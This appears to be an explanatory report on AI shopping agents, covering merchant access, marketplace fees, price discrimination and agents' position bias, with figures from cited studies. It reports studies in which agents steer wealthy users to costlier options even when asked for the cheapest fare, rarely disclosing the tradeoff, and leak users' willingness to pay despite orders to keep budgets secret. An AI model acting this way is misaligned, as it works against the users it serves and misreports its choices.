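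They used three kinds of visitor. The first was a simple program that gave its name and operator with every request. The second was an automated browser that did the same and made no attempt to hide. The third was an ordinary browser on a person's own computer, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step. This browser sent its usual user-agent string. None of the visitors solved a challenge, gave a false identity or tried to buy anything.

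In the largest test, the two visitors that identified themselves tried to read the home pages of 555 sites belonging to clients of two payment companies. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%). That share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, though there were only 35 travel sites.

These figures don't show how many shops would refuse Muse or Comet. The visitors came from a research project that few merchants would recognise, and a shop might admit agents from a provider it knows. The figures also cover only home pages. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants more closely on 29 September 2026 and found that three refused the self-identified visitors at the pages containing the merchants' offers, although the ordinary browser could read all three sites.

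For each merchant, they also wrote a realistic request with a fixed budget and a condition about refunds or cancellation. They split each request into seven criteria, such as the exact item, the total price and the cancellation terms. A criterion counted as decided if the merchant's own pages settled it, even if the answer was bad for the buyer.

| Merchant | Self-identified visitors | Ordinary browser | What the pages left unsettled |
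|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Refused | 6 of 7 criteria decided | The refund, because two policy pages disagreed |
| Resort | Refused | 6 of 7 decided | The total, because the page said nothing about tax |
| Hotel | Refused | 5 of 7 decided | A nightly fee that appeared for some dates only, and the cancellation terms |
| Subscription with hardware | Browser: 3 of 7 decided. Simple program: none | Not tested | Several terms, including hardware price, shipping and tax |

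None of the four sites let the agent confirm that an offer met the whole request. The agent could at least reject the resort's offer, because the page stated the exact cancellation rule, which was too strict for this buyer.

A larger test of 330 online stores, scored by fixed rules instead of a human or AI judge, found the same weakness. The self-identified visitors could work out the full price at only 18 of them. A shop can therefore admit an agent but leave it unable to follow a simple instruction such as "spend no more than $150 in total".

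Refusal also makes shops hard to compare. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues scored each site on 20 measures, covering access, product details, terms, ease of use and evidence for disputes. If they can't reach most of a site's pages, its score depends on the few they can. They therefore report each score with its coverage (the share of tests they could complete) and the range of scores the missing tests would allow. The hotel and the subscription service each scored 50 with self-identified visitors. The hotel's coverage was 15%, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. The subscription service's coverage was 90%, which narrowed the range to 45 to 55. Of the 330 stores, 115 had enough coverage to be ranked.

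The study covers only four merchants, and a single AI assistant judged the results under an author's direction. Still, the difference in access gives providers a reason not to identify their agents. An agent that follows Amazon's request to operate openly may get less of the web than one that looks like a person using Chrome. Some merchants may not have chosen to restrict agents, since two of the four sites answered with a challenge page from an outside bot-management service. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also note that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with ads for sites new to the network.

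### When does a marketplace gain from letting agents in?

A marketplace that admits an agent gets some orders that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But it loses advertising revenue on customers who would have visited the site themselves, and it lets the agent compare its offers with those of other sites.

Suppose a marketplace charges sellers a 15% commission, so it earns $18 on a pair of $120 headphones. It also earns $6 from ads on each order a person places, but no ad revenue when an agent orders. Now suppose 100 people want their agents to shop for them.

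If the marketplace blocks the agent and 60 of the 100 shoppers come to the site themselves, it earns 60 × $24, or $1,440. If it admits the agent, it needs 80 orders at $18 each to earn as much, which is a lot to expect from an agent that also checks other shops. If only 30 of the shoppers would have come themselves, the marketplace needs just 40 agent orders to break even with blocking, and admitting the agent looks much better.

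A marketplace with many loyal customers therefore has more reason to block agents, and a shop that few people would visit on their own has more reason to admit them. This fits what Amazon and Shopify have done. Blocking agents loses Amazon few sales at the moment, because few people buy through them. That could change if people get used to their agents and would rather switch shops than do the shopping themselves.

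Price competition makes admitting agents less attractive to the marketplace. If agents cause its sellers to cut the headphones' price to $100, its commission falls to $15, and it needs 96 agent orders to match the $1,440. Users would save $20 a pair, so their interests can differ sharply from the marketplace's.

A fee can sometimes make up for what a marketplace loses by admitting an agent. If the agent would bring 70 orders at the original price, the marketplace earns $1,260 by admitting it, $180 less than by blocking it. A payment of about $2.60 an order from the agent's provider would cover the difference. The provider might agree if it earns more than that on each order.

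Other products can also affect how a person sees an offer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a marketplace where AI can bring in outside products, and draws on the idea that people give more weight to whatever stands out among their options. A $120 pair of headphones looks cheap next to a $300 pair, but expensive next to a $90 pair from another shop. Retailers have long arranged their products to influence these comparisons. An AI assistant that draws up a shortlist can change what the person compares, and an agent that makes the choice itself removes the person's comparison entirely. A marketplace therefore has to plan its AI and product range together, and anticipate how its sellers will set prices in response.

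### Who charges whom?

So far, plans for agent shopping mostly involve shops paying the agent's side, whereas an entry fee would require the agent's side to pay the shop.

Under a **commission on sales**, the shop pays the agent provider for each order. Meta plans to charge one. OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on purchases through Instant Checkout but no longer takes a commission. A commission is easy for shops to accept because they pay only when they sell something.

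Under payment per request, a site charges automated visitors for each page they open. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and a crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a refusal stating that price. Cloudflare built the system mainly for publishers, whose articles AI companies were copying without sending readers back. A shop could do the same, but it would be charging visitors that may be about to buy something.

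A marketplace can sell a regularly updated copy of its listings. eBay and Bidder's Edge tried to agree on a similar licence but failed. The product feeds that AI companies use today work differently, because sellers supply them in the hope of getting customers.

Under **partner access**, a marketplace admits only agents whose providers have reached an agreement with it. This seems closest to what Amazon wants. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon objected that Perplexity was using the store without "reaching agreement" first. Amazon also prefers to compare agents to delivery apps and travel agencies, which commonly work under contracts with commissions. In return for access, a partner could pay money, share data or leave the marketplace's ads in place.

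### Who ends up bearing the fee?

The company that pays a fee doesn't necessarily bear its cost. Suppose an agent provider takes 5% of each sale from the shop in the earlier example, which buys headphones for $60 and, with a price elasticity of 2, makes the most profit by selling them at $120.

If the shop can set a separate price for agents, the commission raises its most profitable price for them to $126.32. After the 5% commission, the shop keeps $120 a pair, as before. The user pays the whole commission, and the higher price reduces the shop's agent sales by about 10%.

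If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it can't do this. While agents place only a tiny share of orders, the commission barely affects the best single price, so the shop keeps its price at about $120 and bears nearly all of the $6 itself. If agents become common, the price rises for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

Whether the shop should agree to pay depends on how many agent orders come from new customers, meaning people who wouldn't otherwise have bought from it. The shop makes $54 on each agent order after the fee and $60 on a direct one, so it needs at least 10 new customers in every 100 agent orders to break even. A discount shop that sells the same headphones at $75 pays a fee of $3.75 out of a $15 margin, so it needs 25. A percentage commission is therefore hardest on the cheap shops that a comparison agent ought to favour. In Baye and Morgan's model,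 a comparison site sets its listing fee to keep some shops away, which is another reason to expect such fees to keep prices up.

If a shop charges per request, the agent pays even when it doesn't buy, so it will check fewer shops. Suppose prices for the headphones are spread evenly between $90 and $120, and the agent decides in advance how many shops to check. With n shops, the lowest price it finds averages $90 + $30/(n + 1). It should add another shop only if the expected saving is larger than the charge.

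| Charge per shop | Shops worth checking | Average price paid | Total charges | Total cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 16 | $91.76 | $1.60 | $93.36 |
| $0.50 | 7 | $93.75 | $3.50 | $97.25 |
| $1.20 | 4 | $96.00 | $4.80 | $100.80 |

When the charge rises from 10 cents to $1.20, the user pays $3.20 more in charges and $4.24 more for the headphones, so most of the harm comes from the agent searching less. This example is based on the provider passing the charges on to the user and shops keeping their prices the same. In practice, shops would have less reason to offer the $90 price if agents compared them less.

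## Can sellers charge different prices to different agents?

A shop only has to recognise an agent to charge it a different price from people, but it also has to estimate what each user would pay if it wants to price individually. Experiments suggest that an agent can reveal in conversation what its user would pay, even without mentioning a number, and that some agents choose more expensive options for wealthy users even when the seller does nothing.

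### One price for people, another for agents

Cinemas charge children and pensioners less because high prices deter them more than they deter other people. A shop could likewise treat agents as a group and set a separate price for them. It would need to estimate the price elasticity of each group of buyers.

Suppose the shop sells headphones at a price p, and each pair costs it c. A 1% price rise brings in another 0.01 × p on every pair it sells. It also drives away e% of the buyers, each of whom was worth p − c in profit. At the best price these two effects cancel out, so p = e × (p − c), which rearranges to the pricing rule given earlier:

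p = c × e/(e − 1)

For headphones that cost the shop $60, the rule gives these prices:

| Buyers | Elasticity | Best price | Profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that compare many shops | 5 | $75 | $15 |
| People | 3 | $90 | $30 |
| Agents that pay little attention to price | 2 | $120 | $60 |

The elasticities are made up, but they show why agents could pay either more or less than people do. An agent that checks ten shops will notice a cheaper offer that a person would have missed, which raises e. On Pricewatch, where buyers saw offers in order of price, e was 24.9 for one type of memory. At that elasticity, the headphones would cost $62.51.

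An agent's elasticity also depends on its model. If the model chooses mostly by brand or reviews, the agent may seem insensitive to price even when its user cares about price a great deal. When e is 1 or less, the rule has no solution because every price rise increases profit. The shop would keep raising the price until it hit the user's limit, so a user who asked for headphones under $150 would pay about $150.

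A shop could measure a model's price sensitivity more easily than a person's. To test people, it has to quote different prices to thousands of real customers and risk losing some of them. But if it can run the model an agent uses, it can show that model thousands of invented offers overnight. The results would be less reliable for a finished product like Muse, whose instructions and memory the shop can't copy.

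Charging agents a different price could be worthwhile once there are enough of them. Suppose a shop charges everyone $90 and sells 1,000 pairs to agents, for a profit of $30,000. If the agents' price elasticity of demand is 5 at every price, cutting their price to $75 raises sales to them to about 2,490 pairs and profit on those sales to about $37,300, an increase of 24%. But if agents place only one order in 2,000, the price cut adds about 0.01% to the shop's total profit, which probably wouldn't pay for the programming.

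Different prices also give buyers a reason to disguise themselves. If agents pay $75 and people pay $90, people can get the discount by sending an agent or by setting their browser to identify itself as one. If agents pay $120, their providers will want them to look like people. A shop can limit a discount to agents by requiring a signed request, but it can't enforce a surcharge this way because agents can choose not to sign.

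Academic research on agents doesn't appear to have documented a real shop that charges them a different price from people. This is only weak evidence that no shop does it, because detecting it would require requesting the same product as an agent and as a person, at the same time and from the same place, often enough to rule out ordinary price changes. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent both kinds of visitor to real merchants, but they tested access, not prices.

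The closest precedents are prices that vary by location or device. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of Princeton Review, a tutoring company that charged different prices in different parts of the United States. Some online stores charged phone users and computer users different prices, and one travel site showed more expensive hotels to Apple users than to PC users. Shops usually identify a visitor's device from the user-agent string, which is also where some agents put their names. A shop that already prices by device would therefore need to change very little to charge those agents different prices.

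### Pricing the individual

With a group price, a shop charges Ana, who would pay $150 for the headphones, the same as Caro, who would pay $75. To charge them different prices, the shop has to predict each person's willingness to pay from what it knows about them.

The best evidence that this can work comes from ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charged employers $99 a month. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) describes two experiments with its new customers. In the first, ZipRecruiter quoted random prices, and Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model to predict an employer's response to a price from features such as its size and the benefits it offered staff. In the second, they tested the model's prices on new customers.

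The best single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55%. Personalised prices would raise profit by another 19%. Employers as a group would lose. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reports an estimated 23% fall in consumer surplus. But more than 60% of employers, mostly smaller firms, would do better than under the single price.

That last finding depends heavily on the comparison with $327. The 60% did better than they would have at that price, but ZipRecruiter was charging $99 before the experiment. An employer whose personalised price was $250 counts as better off even though its bill has more than doubled. The customers were also businesses that had told ZipRecruiter about themselves, so the results may not carry over to people buying headphones. Dubé and Misra cite earlier work on Netflix in which pricing by demographics alone would have raised profit by only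 0.8%.

Retailers can buy price-targeting software from outside companies. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight of these companies to describe their products. The FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings, based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, from grocery chains to online casinos.

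The software could use a shopper's location, device, past purchases and abandoned carts. It could also record how far someone scrolled or where they moved the mouse. Several of the companies claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and some claimed that margins rose by 1% to 4%.

None of this shows how often shoppers pay a personal price. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that every use case in the FTC staff paper was hypothetical, and that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had promised a complete report. In one case, a shop shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers. Some companies denied that their products set individual prices.

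An agent removes some of these signals. A seller can't tell whether a Muse user is in a hurry from the pointer movements of a browser in Meta's cloud. But an agent that talks to a seller gives the seller a new source of information, which may be better than the signals it removes.

### What an agent gives away by talking

People usually tell an agent something about themselves so that it can choose well. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a seller could infer the most a user would pay from the agent's behaviour.

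In the experiment, one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another played the sales assistant. The shop stocked five pairs, from $49.99 to $399.99. The assistant had to answer honestly, was not allowed to push expensive models, and could give up to 10% off if the buyer asked. After at most four rounds, a third agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It did not see the shop's catalogue, though the transcripts usually included some prices.

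In half of the 720 dialogues, the buyer agent received a description of its user but no budget. One user was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was a consultant who took long flights. Alavi and Nozari privately assigned each of the six descriptions a spending limit between $50 and $500. In the other half, the agent received no description, but was given one of those limits as a budget and strict orders to keep it secret.

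| User described to the agent | Limit | Average estimate from description | Average estimate from secret budget of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | $50 | $88 | $111 |
| Graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $155 |
| Marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $185 |
| Travelling consultant | $200 | $260 | $185 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $377 | $211 |
| Audiophile | $500 | $510 | $222 |

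Alavi and Nozari summarise each column by its slope, the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the limit. The slope was 1.00 with descriptions, so the estimate rose about as much as the limit did. With secret budgets it was 0.21, so the seller still learned something about the limit, but far less.

The agents that had descriptions often repeated them, for example by opening with "I'm a grad student". To test whether the third agent was just guessing what students can afford, Alavi and Nozari used another agent to delete every mention of the user's job, possessions, lifestyle and finances from the transcripts. The slope only fell to 0.93. The third agent now relied on things like whether the buyer hesitated over a $40 difference or asked about the impedance of the drivers.

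They also rewrote the descriptions themselves to remove any financial language. This lowered the slope to 0.85, mostly because of two users. Without the phrase "tight budget" in the description, the student's agent began to consider mid-priced headphones, and the average estimate of the student's $50 limit rose to $142. The third agent also estimated only $236 for a software engineer with a $300 limit. When they deleted all prices from the original transcripts, the third agent still ranked the six users correctly but misjudged the amounts, estimating that the audiophile would pay $1,390.

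The study measured what a seller could infer, but nobody charged these buyers a personal price. All six average estimates from descriptions were above the limit, so a shop that quoted each user the average for their type would have sold nothing. To make sales, it would first have to learn how much to lower its estimates.

A bigger problem is that Alavi and Nozari chose the limits, including the consultant's $200, instead of getting them from real buyers. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also played the buyer, the seller and the reader of the transcripts. The slope of 1.00 could therefore partly measure how well the model's stereotypes of students and audiophiles match the researchers'. Real people vary much more within each type. Even in this study, three different descriptions of a person with a $300 limit led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

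Alavi and Nozari also conclude, without enough evidence, that instructions to the agent can't stop the leak. They deleted information from finished transcripts, but they never gave an agent a description and told it to shop like an average customer. Unlike the others, the agents with secret budgets had no description and were told to keep quiet, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

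### When the user's own agent picks the expensive option

A user can end up paying more because they are wealthy even if the seller learns nothing about them. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave agents access to personal information and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The options and prices were the same for every user, so only the agent's recommendation could differ.

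The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five traits had two possible values, and the users covered every combination, so each of the 16 wealthy users had a poor counterpart who was otherwise identical. Some agents could look up these facts with a tool, while others had to infer them from an inbox of ten emails. For example, an email about taxes mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a wealthy user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one.

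The agent searched 200 options and recommended five. Priyanshu and colleagues compared the average price of those five for wealthy and poor users who made the same request. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area where enough of their answers were valid. The table gives the price gap for some of these eight and for GPT-5-nano, a small model that showed little effect.

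| Model | Insurance gap per month, full profile | Flight gap, full profile | Flight gap, finances blocked | Flight gap, two emails | Flight gap, all ten emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $198 | $4 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $177 | $17 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5 | $191 | $107 | −$11 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $92 | −$1 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $56 | $13 | −$2 | $13 | $5 |

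Only blocking the financial data nearly eliminated the gap, and blocking other data sometimes widened it. Without a user's employment data, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model then gave more weight to the financial data it still had.

Emails had a similar effect even though the agents had no labelled field for wealth. The gap was often larger after the agents read two emails than after they read ten, probably because they read the financial ones first. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails in 97% of the trials where it could read only two.

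A gap isn't necessarily bad for the user. The figures in the table combine several kinds of request, including a plain "Find me a flight". A wealthy person who asks for that may well want a direct flight in a better cabin, and a good human assistant would probably take that into account. Personal information also lowered the average price of flights recommended to poor users by $51, and raised it by $85 for wealthy users.

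This defence doesn't work when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Even when asked for this, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so most of their steering happened when the user hadn't asked for the cheapest flight. In one trial, an agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat to a user who wanted the most affordable fare, although an economy seat was available for $91. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

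A price cap reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The users in this study either had a large investment portfolio or lived from paycheck to paycheck, which probably makes the gaps larger than they would be among ordinary customers. The tests also used models with neutral instructions rather than finished shopping products, whose providers may have added their own instructions. GPT-5-nano looked up the users' finances in 87% of trials but made little use of that information, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

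Sellers can profit from this steering without identifying anyone. Airlines that sell basic and luxury fares have always relied on customers to sort themselves, with the wealthy paying for the better seat. Economists call this second-degree price discrimination. Agents that choose the fare may use their users' tax emails, which the airline could never have seen, and put some people in a more expensive seat than they would have chosen themselves.

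### Agents that bargain with each other

When agents negotiate, every buyer may get a different price. *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings*, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), studied AI agents negotiating consumer purchases. As Alavi and Nozari summarise it, some agents did substantially better than others, and delegating negotiations to agents could lead to overspending and unreasonable deals.

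Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such differences with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 to spend and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with one another on Slack without checking back with them.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

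For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model saved buyers roughly 12%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Someone who sees only one price has nothing to compare it with, so agent users in general may not notice when they get a worse deal.

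Telling agents to bargain hard also made surprisingly little difference. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This is some evidence against the idea, which Hadfield and Koh raise, that users could simply choose how eager their agents are to reach a deal. The asking price had more effect than the instruction to bargain hard, much as a $200 cap had more effect than the word "cheapest".

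These were friendly trades between colleagues, and nobody completed the deals from the mixed markets. A company that negotiates thousands of times a day could put far more effort into its agent than any of these sellers did. If it did, the gap between a free shopping agent and a well-funded sales agent might be larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku.

Even two capable agents with reasonable instructions can fail to agree. Xie models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what the product is worth to the user. The seller's agent promises to leave the user a certain share of that value, and the buyer's agent insists on a certain share. They can trade only if

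(1 − share promised) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − share required) × buyer's estimate

Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent estimates that the headphones are worth $150 to the user, so it asks for $120. The buyer's agent estimates that they are worth $140, so it will pay at most $112. The deal fails even though the headphones cost the shop only $60 and both agents use the same standard for a fair split.

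The estimates in Alavi and Nozari's study would cause this problem. Their consultant had a limit of $200, but the average estimate of that limit was $260. A seller that promised to leave the consultant 20% of $260 would ask for $208, which is over the limit, and lose the sale.

In Xie's model, the seller can offer two kinds of proof, neither of which establishes what the headphones are worth to the user. It can prove that it followed its pricing rule, which protects the buyer from a seller that promises restraint and then charges whatever it likes. Or it can reveal the evidence behind its estimate, which might persuade the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate.

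Letting a seller prove that it is holding back on price can make both sides less aggressive. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove anything prices freely, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the value. When the seller can prove its restraint, it holds back, and the buyer demands only 5%. This result comes from one set of numbers in a theoretical model. Xie also notes that verification can help a seller extract more, since proof of a high estimate makes a high price look justified.

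### Could an agent hide its user?

In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that agents could make personal pricing impossible. An agent could open its own account with a shop, pay with a single-use card and send the order to a parcel locker. The shop would then have no purchase history, home address or browsing record to base a personal price on. Staples, for example, used to vary its online prices by how close a visitor seemed to be to a competitor's store, which it couldn't do if it didn't know the visitor's location.

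Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a delivery address, payment data or a recognisable device could undo all this. Today's agents are only partly anonymous. Muse pays with a one-time card number, but it may also sign in to the user's existing shop account, and most people want parcels delivered to their homes.

Alavi and Nozari's results suggest that a seller can treat anonymous buyers differently if their agents talk to it, even without names, addresses or histories. This is a more serious difficulty for the argument for anonymity, because Mukherjee and Chang expect a seller without such data to treat all anonymous buyers alike. The argument is therefore strongest when an agent reads posted prices and buys without a conversation.

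Anonymity also doesn't protect users from a price that applies to all agents. It would hurt some users, because personal pricing includes discounts. Caro can afford the headphones at $75 but not at $120, so she can buy them only if the shop recognizes her and offers the lower price. Most of the employers in the ZipRecruiter study would also have been better off with personal prices than with a single price of $327.

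People without agents would remain exposed to price discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang expect the best privacy tools to go first to people with money and technical skill, so they suggest that governments could subsidise agents or require large platforms to offer them free. They also point out that anonymous purchases leave no record of who paid what, which makes discrimination harder to prove. Retailers would have another reason to turn agents away.

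### Which defences might work?

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences and test none of them:

- An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the agent contacts the seller.
- The agent could present a different persona in each session.
- A service could pool many users' shopping so that no seller can connect a conversation with a particular person.

The generic request looks the most promising, since an agent can't reveal information it doesn't have. Without that information it may ask the wrong questions, but much of the work of matching products to the user could happen after the conversation with the shop. One agent could collect the prices and specifications of all five pairs of headphones without any description of the user, and a second agent, which has that description but no contact with the shop, could choose among them.

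Changing personas is a less convincing defense, because if a student's agent acts like an audiophile, the shop may quote it a higher price or show it the wrong products. Pooling would stop a shop from building a profile over many purchases, but the shop could still raise its price during a conversation without knowing who the buyer is.

Users can also limit the agent's own access to data, to defend against steering rather than leaks. This works if they can block the information that matters. Blocking one labelled field for finances was enough in Priyanshu and colleagues' tests of profiles, but an agent with access to email can find the same facts there. Partial blocking can also backfire. GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew when the model lost access to employment data, and Dubé and Misra found several cases in which giving the seller less data left customers with even less surplus.

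A price cap is simple and has some experimental support. It limits the damage from steering, and the agents in Alavi and Nozari's study revealed much less when they were given only a secret number. But the user has to choose the cap well. A cap of $150 doesn't stop an agent from paying $149 for headphones it could have bought for $90, and a seller that discovers the cap can raise its price to match.

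An agent could check a product's price both through the user's account and as a guest, then buy at the lower price. This would catch differences in posted prices, but not a coupon that the shop emails only to some customers or a negotiated price. Disclosure laws could help where they require a shop to say that a price is personalized.

Sellers may find it in their own interest not to overcharge agents that keep records. In Xie's model, an excessive offer damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, because the agent remembers who made it. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) with customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. An agent could notice such differences much more often than a person does.

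A buyer's strongest protection is probably being able to buy from another shop. A seller that knows the consultant would pay $200 for headphones still can't charge more than $90 if the agent can buy the same pair elsewhere for $90. Alavi and Nozari's buyers had only one shop to deal with, so the results are most worrying for purchases where an agent can't easily find the same thing from another seller, such as a used bike or a repair job.

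## How far do wording, badges and position steer an agent's choice?

Competition may stop a seller from charging an agent's user more, but the seller can still try to get the agent to pick its product. It can add a cue, meaning wording or a badge, such as "best-seller", that may change the agent's choice while the product and price stay the same. Marketplaces also decide where each product appears, which matters if an agent has a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears. In simulated shops, the effect of cues and position has ranged from none to almost complete control of the choice, depending on the model and on how similar the products were.

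### A mock shop with shuffled products

The effect of position is hard to measure in a real shop because shops tend to put their most popular products first. An agent that usually buys the first pair of headphones may be responding to the pair's position or to whatever made it popular. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues separated the two effects in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by building a mock shop, ACES, and shuffling its products.

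The shop shows eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to choose something that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only 3 Remaining" tags to random products (the number remaining varied). Because the order was random, good products were no more likely than bad ones to be in the top row, so if products sold better there, position had to be the cause.

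To measure each effect, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. It gives every product a score that depends on its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The chance that the agent picks a product is

exp(the product's score) / (the sum of exp(score) over all eight products)

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being picked by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being picked would rise to 24%. The same tag would raise it to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag would lower the 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, although a seller that pays for an ad usually gets a better position too. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to pick the product.

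If all eight products were identical and position made no difference, each would have a 12.5% chance. The estimates imply something quite different:

| Model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Bottom row, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 10% |

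All three models favoured the top row, but each chose a different position in it most often. A marketplace therefore has no single best slot to assign or sell.

The models also preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. An extra 0.1 stars would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The models' price elasticities were between 1.6 and 2.2, which Allouah and colleagues consider broadly similar to those of human shoppers choosing between brands. Under the pricing rule from the previous section, a shop whose headphones cost it $60 would charge $160 at an elasticity of 1.6 and $110 at 2.2.

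Some choices were plainly mistakes. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Older models did worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to pick the cheapest listing in more than 63% of trials when the discount was 1%. Larger discounts made these errors much rarer.

Models also differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Two brands of stapler sold nothing. Because models differ, changing the model can suddenly change demand. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and a good deal of market share moved between products that hadn't changed.

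### First in the list, or first to reply

Position bias persists when an agent uses a product feed instead of web pages. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain text list and no images. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

An agent in ACES sees all its options at once, whereas an agent in a real shop has to decide which listings to open before choosing one. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied both steps in 7,000 sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open listings further down, but rank affected them less. They were least likely to open those in the middle, which wasn't true of people. Language models often make less use of material in the middle of a long text, and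 this may be the same weakness.

Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. More reasoning also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Reasoning costs providers money, so they might set agents on free or cheap plans to reason less, which could give those users more position bias. This is a guess that neither study tested.

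Timing can matter far more than rank. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which buyers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, and receive offers they can accept. When the search results contained three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. In ACES, by contrast, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first place. List position probably mattered less in *Magentic Marketplace* because the agents had only three options and exchanged messages with the businesses before choosing.

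The order in which offers arrived, however, had a large effect. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, but with contractors it still took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, apparently without comparing it with the others.

Suppose three shops offer the same headphones at $90, $100 and $110, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first offer pays $100 on average, $10 more than one that waits for all three and picks the cheapest. When agents take the first offer, the $110 shop would gain more from a faster server than from a lower price.

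As the number of search results given to these agents rose from three towards 100, consumer surplus fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. Agents' ability to check many shops with little effort, the usual economic argument for using them, helps only if they wait for those shops to reply before accepting an offer.

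### What is a cue worth in dollars?

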